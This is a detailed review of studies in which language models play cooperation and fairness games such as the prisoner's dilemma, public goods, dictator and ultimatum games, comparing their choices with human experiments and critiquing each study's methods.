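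Affonso's distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is doubtful. He likens grudge-holders to grim trigger, but a perfect tit-for-tat player has a forgiveness of zero and would also count as a grudge-holder under his cut-offs. GPT-4.1 meets the cut-offs for a grudge-holder too, yet he lists it as a strict reciprocator. The difference between Claude's forgiveness (4% to 9%) and Gemini 3's (0% to 3%) is real but small, and it does not show that Gemini 3 never returns to cooperation.

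The models differ more clearly in the last round, when opponents can no longer retaliate. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of its final rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round nine but in none of its 61 final rounds. Opus 4.6 seldom cooperated after a defection, so many of its last-round defections were probably replies to opponents who had just defected. Its play stayed close to tit-for-tat to the end.

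Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, because their written reasons mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. He concedes that the models may instead not apply backward induction to these games. Both explanations predict the same moves here. The pattern also varies within the Claude family, as Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 61% to 32% in the last round.

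Differences in opponents account for part of the gap in cooperation rates between the frontier Claude models (69.0% to 71.5%) and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%). From round two onwards, 72% of Opus 4.6's decisions followed a cooperative move by the opponent, compared with 50% of Haiku's. Over those rounds, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. If Haiku had kept its own reciprocation and forgiveness but faced Opus's mix of moves, its rate would have been 51% by the formula above, which would remove almost half of the gap. Haiku may have provoked some of the defections it met, but its opponents also differed from Opus's, because Haiku played against other language models, including GPT-5 Nano, and Opus did not.

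#### Changes between generations

Newer versions of OpenAI's small models cooperated less, with rates falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, and from 15.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation in Google's Flash models instead rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. These comparisons are among the more reliable in the dataset because all the models were tested in the larger design, with repeated trials and the same set of possible opponents.

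Other models from the same companies don't follow these trends. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while the rate fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company and version number are therefore poor predictors of how a new model will play. The dataset includes no models from mid-2026 or later, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

Ratios can make changes between models look larger than they are. In Affonso's figures, defection rises from about 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 94% for GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Yet he writes that someone who upgraded from the first to the second would find the new model defecting 33 times more often. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

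#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Each frontier model played one trial against each opponent in each game, so chance can have a large effect on the results. Opus 4.6's rate is based on 72 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 56, and the 95% interval for Gemini's rate runs from 25.6% to 45.9%. By comparison, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses 30 runs per condition for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Affonso registered tests with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale, so the rates describe play under essentially one style of prompt.

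The trials missing from Affonso's dataset come from the larger design, for which a supplementary table lists 47,969 trials instead of the stated 54,560, about 12% fewer. Unreadable replies cannot explain the gap, because Affonso puts them below 1%. If the missing trials came mostly from particular games or opponents, their absence could shift the cooperation rates.

### Contributions over rounds in one model family

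Affonso's models differ in maker, size and training at once. To isolate some of these differences, Teo used a single family, Qwen 2.5, in a ten-round public goods game. He varied model size (six versions from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), temperature, numerical compression, wording, and whether the model had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In each of the 360 combinations, 24 groups of four played with 20 points per round and a return of 0.4, matching a human experiment in St. Gallen with 96 participants.

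The human contributions fell by 0.91 points per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 points per round. The steepest decline in any combination was 0.63 points per round. No combination reproduced the human distribution of contributions.

Teo also asked three of the models how much they would give if the other players each gave 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 points. The slope of the answers measures conditional cooperation. A slope of 0.5 means that a player gives half a point more when the others each give one point more. The slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 in the 1.5B model, from 0.25 to 0.34 in the 7B model and from 0.47 to 0.70 in the 32B model, depending on temperature. Teo puts the slope for human conditional cooperators between 0.5 and 0.7, so the largest model responded to others about as strongly as they do.

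Teo explains why responsive answers occur alongside flat contributions using level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps of reasoning they take about one another. In the standard example, the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. A level-0 player guesses around 50, a level-1 player expects this and guesses 33, and a level-2 player guesses 22. In his account, a model retrieves a level that its training has linked to the type of game and keeps it, without updating its expectations from round to round.

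The public goods results are weak evidence of how deeply players reason. Giving nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, so a selfish player at any level of reasoning above zero would contribute nothing. A contribution schedule that rises with what others give is evidence of conditional cooperation. Flat or rising contributions over the rounds don't rule out updating either. Suppose every player gives 5 points plus 0.6 times what the others gave on average in the previous round. If they all start at 10, they give 11, then 11.6, then about 12, and level off at 12.5, so contributions rise even though each player responds to the others in every round.

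The tests of the game's ending are better evidence for Teo's account. The instruction-tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 points more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game had ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one. It distinguished between the two types of game but did not adjust to its position in the finite one. However, the prompts asked for only a number, which left the model little room to work backwards from the end. Repeating the tests with prompts that invite written reasoning would show whether the model cannot do backward induction or just does not do it unprompted.

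### Small models compared with people over 100 rounds

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether five small open models play like people. They took the payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and the neutral action names, blue and yellow, from a 100-round human experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022). In that experiment, people who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people whose partners changed. Reciprocity would produce this difference, because a fixed partner can return a favour later.

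The models did not reproduce the expected fall in cooperation when partners change. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87% in both versions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi-mini's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Fontana and colleagues had already found in 2024 that some frontier models of the time cooperated more than people.

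The study is too small to establish how any one of these models plays. The results appear to come from a single 100-round trial per model and condition, and Gao and Raffo leave independent repetitions to future work. The two conditions also differed in more than whether partners changed. When partners changed, a model that could remember past rounds played against one that could not, and the prompt left out the history with specific opponents. The printed prompt also lists blue, the cooperative choice, first, so a model that always picked the first option would make the same choices as Qwen.

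### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

The best-known evidence that reasoning before acting affects how much language models cooperate comes from Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. The title refers to a human study in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good, though researchers still dispute how to interpret this finding. Li and Shirado asked whether models show a similar pattern when they reason first.

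GPT-4o first played a one-shot public goods game. Four players each had 100 points and chose whether to contribute all of them or none. The experimenter doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each contributed point returned 0.5 points to its giver. In 100 trials without a reasoning step, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time. When it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first, it contributed 33% of the time, and most of the drop occurred by five or six steps. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%. Asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong, so this test is weaker evidence about reasoning.

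They then compared four pairs of models, each with one version that reasons before answering. Every cell in the table comes from 100 trials.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 49.6% / 42.0% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47.3% / 29.7% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
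| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 48.8% / 27.6% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41.0% / 32.1% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning version gave or cooperated less in every comparison. The size of the effect varied greatly, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Results on costly punishment were mixed. As a bystander who could punish a player for taking from another, o1 punished in 59% of trials and GPT-4o in 98%, while DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than V3.

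The fixed order of options may have inflated some of these differences, since Option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it in at least 96 of 100 trials in all four games with two options. If the model tends to choose whichever option comes first, reasoning would lower both cooperation and punishment by weakening that tendency. Option order cannot explain all the results, because GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13% of trials when the victim itself could punish, and the dictator game, where the response is a number, also shows a decline.

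In a third experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high level and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. These earnings appear to be the whole group's gain over its endowments, which can be at most 4,000. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started out cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners in mixed groups, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

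#### Deliberation

To test whether deliberation itself causes defection, a researcher has to keep the model the same and change only how much it reasons. Most of Li and Shirado's pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models don't meet this condition, because the reasoning versions had additional training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the exception, and switching on its extended thinking lowered cooperation by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% in a comparison that also kept the model the same, so the effect of deliberation can vary widely between models.

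Reasoning often has little effect on cooperation in repeated games. In Affonso's data, a thinking phase changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by no more than two percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 even cooperated more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%).

One reason for the difference is that defection always earns more in a one-shot dilemma, but in a repeated game the best reply depends on the partner. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this dependence in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five fixed strategies, and the prompt indicated that another round was likely. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured the probabilities it assigned to the opponent's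 possible strategies and to its own next move.

Against an opponent who always cooperated, the model leaned towards cooperation in the early rounds. Once it had identified the opponent, it switched to defection, which earns the most against someone who never retaliates. When it correctly identified a tit-for-tat opponent, it cooperated. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, however, it settled on the wrong opponent, often one who always defects, and then tended to defect itself. In 94.6% of these errors, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. The effect of deliberation thus depended on the opponent and on whether the model recognised it. This evidence comes from one small model, but it fits the mixed results above.

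#### Training

Training is the more likely explanation for the large gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates at a high rate, so a newer and more capable model does not necessarily defect more. Affonso lists that model without a thinking phase, however, so its result is not evidence that deliberation is harmless to cooperation. de Melo and colleagues point out that their older and newer models differ in training data, human feedback, size and safety tuning as well as in reasoning. Their newer models can all use extended thinking, yet in the last of 20 rounds they ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, so models that can reason do not all play the same way.

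The older models did not always cooperate at high rates either. GPT-4o cooperated only 42.9% of the time in de Melo and colleagues' repeated game, compared with 95% in Li and Shirado's one-shot version. The 42.9% is an average over generous and extortionate opponents with good, bad and unknown reputations.

Teo's comparison within one model family is more direct evidence for the role of training. Instruction-tuned models contributed more in round one than base models of the same size, and no other setting he varied affected round-one contributions as much. However, the prompts also differed, since base models completed a sentence about what a participant contributes, while tuned models answered a question.

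#### The stated goal

Reasoning about a choice requires a goal, which the prompt may or may not state. Tewolde and colleagues told their players to maximise their own points, which makes defection the correct choice in a one-shot game. Li and Shirado stated no goal, but in one of their examples GPT-4o introduced a selfish one by ending its list of steps with "ensure self-interest". When a model adopts a goal while reasoning and then defects, it is hard to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the goal.

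Models told to pursue a selfish goal do not always play selfishly. Gao and Raffo told their models to choose only to maximise their total points and to answer with a single letter, and Qwen 2.5 7B still cooperated every time. Teo's competitive wording called the other players rivals and told players to maximise their own earnings. Larger models contributed less under this wording than under the cooperative one, while smaller models contributed more. A goal seems to affect play only if the model can work out which move serves it.

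An experiment to separate the effects of the goal and deliberation would need to switch each on and off in the same model and randomise the order of options. Affonso did not run his goal framings at scale, and Bin Tareaf changed one setting at a time, so neither study shows how the two interact.

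## Giving, refusing unfair offers and punishing for others

A move in a repeated dilemma reflects both how much a player values the other's earnings and what it expects the other to do next. Three one-shot games largely remove the role of expectations. A dictator faces no reply, a responder in the ultimatum game already knows the offer, and a bystander who can punish an unfair division has no stake in it. A player gives up points to share, refuse or punish, so its choice should show how much it will sacrifice for another person or for a norm. This is harder to infer for language models, because the fair answer to each game is well known and a model can give it without weighing that sacrifice.

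### Dictators who give half

People playing the dictator game give away 28% on average. Early studies found that GPT-3.5 tended to share fairly, and researchers then asked whether giving a model a human persona would make it play more like a person. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2024) tested different personas and framings on several model families. Human-like personas did not make the models give as people do. How closely a model matched people depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but Ma found no clear pattern.

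In *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested how stable a model's giving is without personas. They wrote ten neutral versions of a request to divide $10 with another participant, and gave each version to eight models ten times. They then tried eight variants each of the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, changing one element at a time. The system prompt is a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message. Most of the models were small or older, such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

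Most of the models usually split the sum evenly. Otherwise, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and favoured itself more often than the others did. Each model converted its own free-form answer into numbers, which could introduce errors such as confusing the amount kept with the amount given. That mistake would make a selfish division look generous, but it would not change an even split, so it does not affect the main result.

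Long system prompts changed giving the most. DeepSeek's own chatbot prompt made four of the eight models more generous, and Grok's did the same for three. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" and Claude's much longer one both had little effect. The findings for Llama conflict, since the paper lists it both among the models that these prompts made more generous and among those they did not significantly change. Gemini's giving was the least stable. It gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share, and it was far more generous when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

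A model's average giving can resemble people's even if its individual choices are distributed differently. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, o1 gave 42% on average, which suggests mild generosity. But it gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials, and the reported mean and standard deviation are almost exactly what they would be if it gave half in the other 84. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 27.6%, close to the human 28%, but its gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, while human dictators range from giving nothing to giving half or more. R1 might therefore pass a test that compares averages and still be a poor stand-in for people. None of the twelve models that Bin Tareaf tested passed such a test, which allowed a margin of 5 percentage points around the human average.

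### What changes inside a model that gives more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind giving in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4%. Adding to the prompt that the model was "a generous decision maker" raised this to 49.1%, and replacing "generous" with "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The researchers took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts and averaged them, weighted by probability, instead of sampling replies. If the model assigned "50" a probability of 80% and "0" a probability of 20%, the average would be 40.

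They compared the model's internal activity under the two personas using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express this activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They calculated how strongly each feature aligned with the difference between "generous" and "selfish", then discarded features that behaved inconsistently across eight more pairs of prompts with other sums and wordings. From the rest, they kept the 2,048 that aligned most strongly, about 0.024% of all features.

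To test whether these features affect the choice or are only associated with it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt while the model processed the generous one. Replacing 328 features that were relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Replacing 327 features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6.

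They also built an intervention that works without a persona. They added up the differences in feature activity between the two prompts to form a vector **f** for each layer, and shifted the model's internal state **h** along it:

**h**′ = **h** + α**f**.

Positive values of α moved the neutral model towards an even split, and negative values moved it towards giving nothing. The same vector also worked in games that were not used to construct it. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its endowment without intervention, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Answers to three numerical puzzles with no social content hardly changed, so the vector does not simply make the model write larger numbers.

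These experiments are good evidence that the features influence Llama's choices, but it is less clear that the features represent altruism. Steering in the "generous" direction also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, whereas a responder who wanted to be generous to the proposer would accept smaller offers. A tendency towards equal division fits both results better. The vector also comes from a pair of personas, so adding it may work much like adding the word "generous" to the prompt, and may not explain why the neutral model gives 46.4%.

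Without steering, Llama gave more than people did in the dictator game but sent only about a third of the human average in the trust game.

### Finding the offer that a model refuses

Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game is punishment by the injured party. Refusing 20 points out of 100 takes four points from the proposer for each point the responder gives up, while refusing 40 takes only 1.5. The responder therefore gives up more to punish a smaller offence, so a responder who cares about both money and fairness should refuse offers below some threshold and accept those above it.

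Researchers can ask models for the lowest offer they would accept. When Li and Shirado did this, the average answer was 10 points for GPT-4o, 7 for o1 and 22 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's average was a tenth of the sum, although as a dictator it gave away exactly half in 99% of trials. But the models were not responding to actual offers, and GPT-4o's answers varied so much (a standard deviation of 12 points) that its average is a poor guide to what it would do.

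Watching a model respond to offers avoids this problem, but in self-play the same model also makes the offers, and it may never make one low enough to reveal the minimum it would accept. Qwen3-14B's offers in the ordinary game averaged exactly half, with no variation between runs. A responder that is only offered 50, and accepts, would produce the same results whether its minimum was 5 or 45.

The problem was more serious when Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs to test whether models compute their threshold for refusing offers or recall it from the literature. Refusing now gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who follows the payoffs should refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the usual human threshold refuses only offers below about a third of the sum. These responders would act differently only on offers between 30 and 40, and seven of the nine models with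 usable data never made such an offer.

Bin Tareaf therefore had a program make the offers instead of the models. It presented each responder with nine fixed offers, twenty times each, first with nothing paid for refusing and then with 40 points paid.

| Offer | Gain from accepting if refusal pays 0 | Gain from accepting if refusal pays 40 | Reply that earns most if refusal pays 40 | Reply from a remembered human threshold |
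|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 25 | 25 | −15 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 | 30 | −10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 33 | 33 | −7 | Refuse | Accept |
| 37 | 37 | −3 | Refuse | Accept |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | Either | Accept |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | Accept | Accept |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | Accept | Accept |

Accepting an offer of 37 earns a responder 37 points in the ordinary game, but when refusal earns 40, accepting it means giving up 3 points. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusal earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Its new threshold was close to the human one, although a higher threshold would have earned it more points.

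The twelve models responded to the change as follows. A threshold here is the highest offer that a model refuses.

| Response when refusal starts paying 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill (37) |
| Threshold moves partway | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| Threshold moves the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral 7B (from 50 to 45) |
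| Threshold appears, but at the human value | Qwen3-32B (30) |
| Threshold does not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| No threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

Two of these classifications are debatable. A model offered 40 earns the same whether it accepts or refuses when refusal also pays 40, so Qwen2.5-7B's new threshold seems to suit the payoffs as well as R1-Distill's does. Mistral's threshold fell when it should have risen, but it ended up closer to the one that earns the most. R1-Distill is still the clearest case, because it refused every offer up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. It is also the only one of the twelve models with reasoning training. All twelve are small open-weight models, so the counts are not evidence about frontier models.

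An overall rejection rate would hide these differences, and only the pattern of refusals across the offers shows what kind of rule a model uses. A responder who refuses the four lowest of the nine offers and accepts the rest has a rejection rate of 44%, and so does one who refuses four at random. Counting the decisions that fit the payoffs is only a little better. When refusal pays 40, a model that refuses everything makes the decision that fits the payoffs on six of the nine offers (67%). A model that repeats the human threshold does so on seven (78%), enough to meet the 70% that Bin Tareaf requires for following the payoffs.

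Bin Tareaf argues that a threshold is evidence of something like a preference only if it exists and moves with the incentive. This is a good test for a responder that prefers more points for itself, but a responder with other preferences can fail it. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, accepting produces 100 points in total and refusing only 40, so a responder that preferred the largest total would also accept every offer. Qwen3-8B may also accept any offer regardless of the payoffs. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the responder more than 100 points for refusing and checking whether the model still accepts.

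### Punishing on behalf of someone else

In the third-party punishment game of Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), the dictator has 100 units to divide, and each unit the observer spends on punishment takes three from the dictator. Because observers choose how much to spend, the game measures how punishment grows as the division becomes more unfair.

Observers can make selfishness unprofitable without spending very much. *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment* analyses the game on the assumption that an observer spends *k* units for each unit of difference between the dictator's share and the recipient's. A dictator who transfers *m*, up to half, then ends up with

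100 − *m* − 3*k*(100 − 2*m*).

Each extra unit transferred costs the dictator 1 and saves 6*k* in punishment, so the dictator earns more by giving when *k* is above 1/6. At that threshold, a punisher spends about 17 units to punish a dictator who transfers nothing.

*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people across 15 small-scale societies punished less when the dictator had given more. The same review cites evidence that people who punish on others' behalf gain a reputation for trustworthiness. Players can't earn that reputation in an anonymous one-shot game, but they may still punish out of habit from daily life.

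The evidence on language models is limited and comes mainly from two studies. Neither study tested a model released after May 2025 or let the observer choose how much to spend.

Li and Shirado presented each model with a single case as a bystander. One participant had gained 30 points by taking from another, who lost 50, and the model could pay 6 points to remove the 30. GPT-4o nearly always paid, but it seldom paid the same amount when it was the injured party. The offences were different, so these results don't establish that GPT-4o is more willing to defend others than itself. The bystander saw somebody take points, whereas the injured party had a partner who failed to give any. Each game also had only one offence, so the study can't show whether the models punish serious offences more than minor ones.

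*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied both the unfairness of the split and the cost of punishing it. In its version of the game, one player divided 30 points with another in one of six ways, from 15:15 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points could pay a fixed price, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each of 1,017 people faced all 60 combinations of split and price. So did 1,017 agents from each of four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), with personas copied from the human participants.

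People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished far more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the division went from 15:15 to 16:14, and further inequality made little difference. They would take all 16 points from a player who had kept two more than the other. The models also responded less to the price than people did, though o3-mini and R1 came closer to the human pattern than V3. GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment cost more.

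Part of the gap between models and people comes from the procedure. Before each decision, the researchers asked both to rate how they felt about the division. When they left these questions out, punishment fell, and it fell by more for GPT-3.5, V3 and R1 than for people. Of the four models, only o3-mini did not show this larger drop. The high punishment rates of the other three were measured with the questions included.

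Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like processes guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative rating then makes a choice consistent with it, as it might after writing down a reason. Asking for the rating changes the choice, but this does not show that the rating describes a state that existed before the question. In the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied, features associated with positive or negative sentiment had little effect on giving, while features associated with fairness and self-interest had a large effect. This result comes from a different model and game, so it only weakly supports the simpler explanation.

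### Points that buy nothing

Points are worth nothing to a language model outside the game, so its gifts and punishments probably involve no real sacrifice. Einwiller and colleagues mention a lack of self-interest as one possible reason for the even splits they found. Liu and colleagues suggest that without real stakes, models may apply a rule such as "punish unfairness" more rigidly than people do.

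Johnson and Obradovich (2022) argued in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* that a model may answer falsely when dishonesty has no consequences for it, and they proposed a way to attach incentives to its decisions. In their follow-up, *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), OpenAI models earned credits that buy the models' own services. The models first chose a payoff for themselves from a range, with nobody else affected. They then played dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the experimenter or a charity.

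The credits do little to answer the objection, because a model without memory between calls cannot use them later. The choice the model makes when nobody else is affected is more informative. If it takes the largest amount then, but gives up part of it when somebody else is affected, the difference is probably due to the recipient.

The best reply to the objection is that a consistent pattern of choices, which economists often call a "preference", helps predict what an agent will do whether or not it values the points. When an agent bargains with a client's money, the client has a stake in the outcome even though the agent doesn't. Human experiments sometimes involve little money too. Liu and colleagues paid 0.01 yuan per point, so the most expensive punishment cost a participant 0.09 yuan, and people still punished less as the price rose.

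This reply works only if a model's choices respond sensibly when the payoffs change. R1-Distill's refusals meet this condition, but GPT-3.5 punished more as the price of punishing rose, so its punishment cannot measure how much it would pay to uphold a norm.

An even split in the ordinary dictator game does not show whether a model is acting on a preference or repeating a stock answer, because the recipient always gets one point for each point given. Zhang and colleagues tested their steering vector on versions in which the recipient gets 4 points, or a quarter of a point, for each point given. These versions could also distinguish the two explanations. A dictator with 100 points who wants equal earnings should give 20 in the first version and 80 in the second. One who wants the largest total should give everything in the first and nothing in the second. A model that gives 50 in both is probably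 repeating the stock answer.

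## Paying to punish in the public goods game

In the punishment stage of a public goods game, players see how much each of the others gave before they decide whom to punish. In the most common version, each point a player spends on punishment removes 3 points from the target. Unlike the bystander in the third-party game, a punisher here has lost points to the free rider and may recover them if the free rider gives more in later rounds.

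### The arithmetic of punishment

In the earlier example with four players and a return of 0.4, three full contributors earn 24 each while the free rider earns 44, a gain of 12 over contributing. Four points of punishment in total remove exactly 12, and anything above that makes free riding unprofitable. In general, a player who withholds *d* points gains (1 − *m*) × *d*. If each point of punishment removes *e* points, the others can make this unprofitable by spending more than

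(1 − *m*) × *d* / *e*.

For somebody who withholds only 5 points, the threshold is a single point.

Contributors must spend more to bring the free rider's earnings down to their own. If each contributor spends 2.5 points, the free rider loses 22.5 and everyone ends with 21.5, only 1.5 points more than if nobody had contributed.

Punishment leaves the group poorer in the round in which it happens. A contributed point brings the group a net gain of 0.6, while a punishment point costs the punisher 1 and the target 3. In each round, therefore,

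group earnings = 80 + 0.6 × total contributions − 4 × total punishment points.

With one free rider and no punishment, the group earns 116 points a round. The 7.5 points of punishment reduce this to 86. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns 128 a round, 12 more than the original 116. At that rate, it takes two and a half rounds to recover the 30 points lost.

One contributor could make free riding unprofitable by spending 5 points, which would leave the free rider with 29, less than the 32 from contributing. If the free rider then gave everything in the next round, the punisher would earn 32 instead of 24, a gain of 8 for 5 points spent. But the other two contributors would gain the same 8 points without spending anything. If two contributors spend 2.5 points each and the third spends nothing, the punishers end the round with 21.5 and the third keeps 24. The third is a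 second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others.

Punishment is therefore also a public good, and each player is tempted to let others provide it. Punishing in the last round cannot bring any later benefit, so players who want only points will not do it. Free riders then go unpunished, and nobody contributes. The same holds for every earlier round, by backward induction, if players know when the game will end.

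The problem also appears in models of evolution, where successful strategies spread. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), punishers contribute and pay a cost γ to impose a larger fine β on each defector in their group. Cooperators who never punish contribute the same amount but avoid the cost of punishing. They can therefore displace punishers, and once punishers are gone, defectors can spread again.

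### How people use the option

People punish even when they cannot gain by it. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), a working paper that preceded their 2000 article of the same title, Fehr and Gächter had groups of four play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members at random after every round. Everyone knew when the game would end. The computer listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation or punish a particular person for an earlier round.

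Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment, depending on the condition. In the most cooperative condition, 82.5% of participants still contributed their full endowment in the final round. Participants punished free riders more the further their contributions fell below those of the others.

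Each punishment point in this experiment took away 10% of what the target had earned in the first stage, and the price rose from 1 for one point to 4 for three points and 30 for ten. In the example above, a point would take 4.4 from the free rider but only 2.4 from a contributor. Three contributors paying 1 each could take 13.2 from the free rider, whereas one acting alone would have to pay 4 to do so. Sharing the punishment therefore made it cheaper, and each point took more from free riders than from contributors, neither of which is true in the version where paying 1 point removes 3.

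*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) adapted the design of Fehr and Gächter's second study, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), for 1,120 students in 16 cities. The payoffs were the same as in the example. Each point a player spent on punishment took 3 points from the target, and a player could spend up to 10 points on each target. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, over all ten rounds in nine of the cities.

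| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The option to punish had an at least weakly significant positive effect on contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and no significant effect in the other five. Teo, citing the studies of 2002 and 2008, reports that punishment raises human contributions in the final round by about 12 points, from 3.0 to 15.2. Final-round gains tend to be larger than ten-round averages because contributions without punishment usually decline. Even so, a benchmark of 12 points describes places where punishment works well, and a model whose contributions did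 not rise with punishment would resemble the students in Athens or Muscat.

The cities differed mainly in whom people punished. Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, where participants spent an average of 0.96 points punishing a member who had given 1 to 10 points less than they had, and 2.74 points punishing one who had given 11 to 20 less. In some other cities, people punished generous members as harshly as free riders. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its participants contributed (rank correlation −0.90). Across groups, each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 points lower in the later rounds, or 1.3 points lower after controlling for differences between cities.

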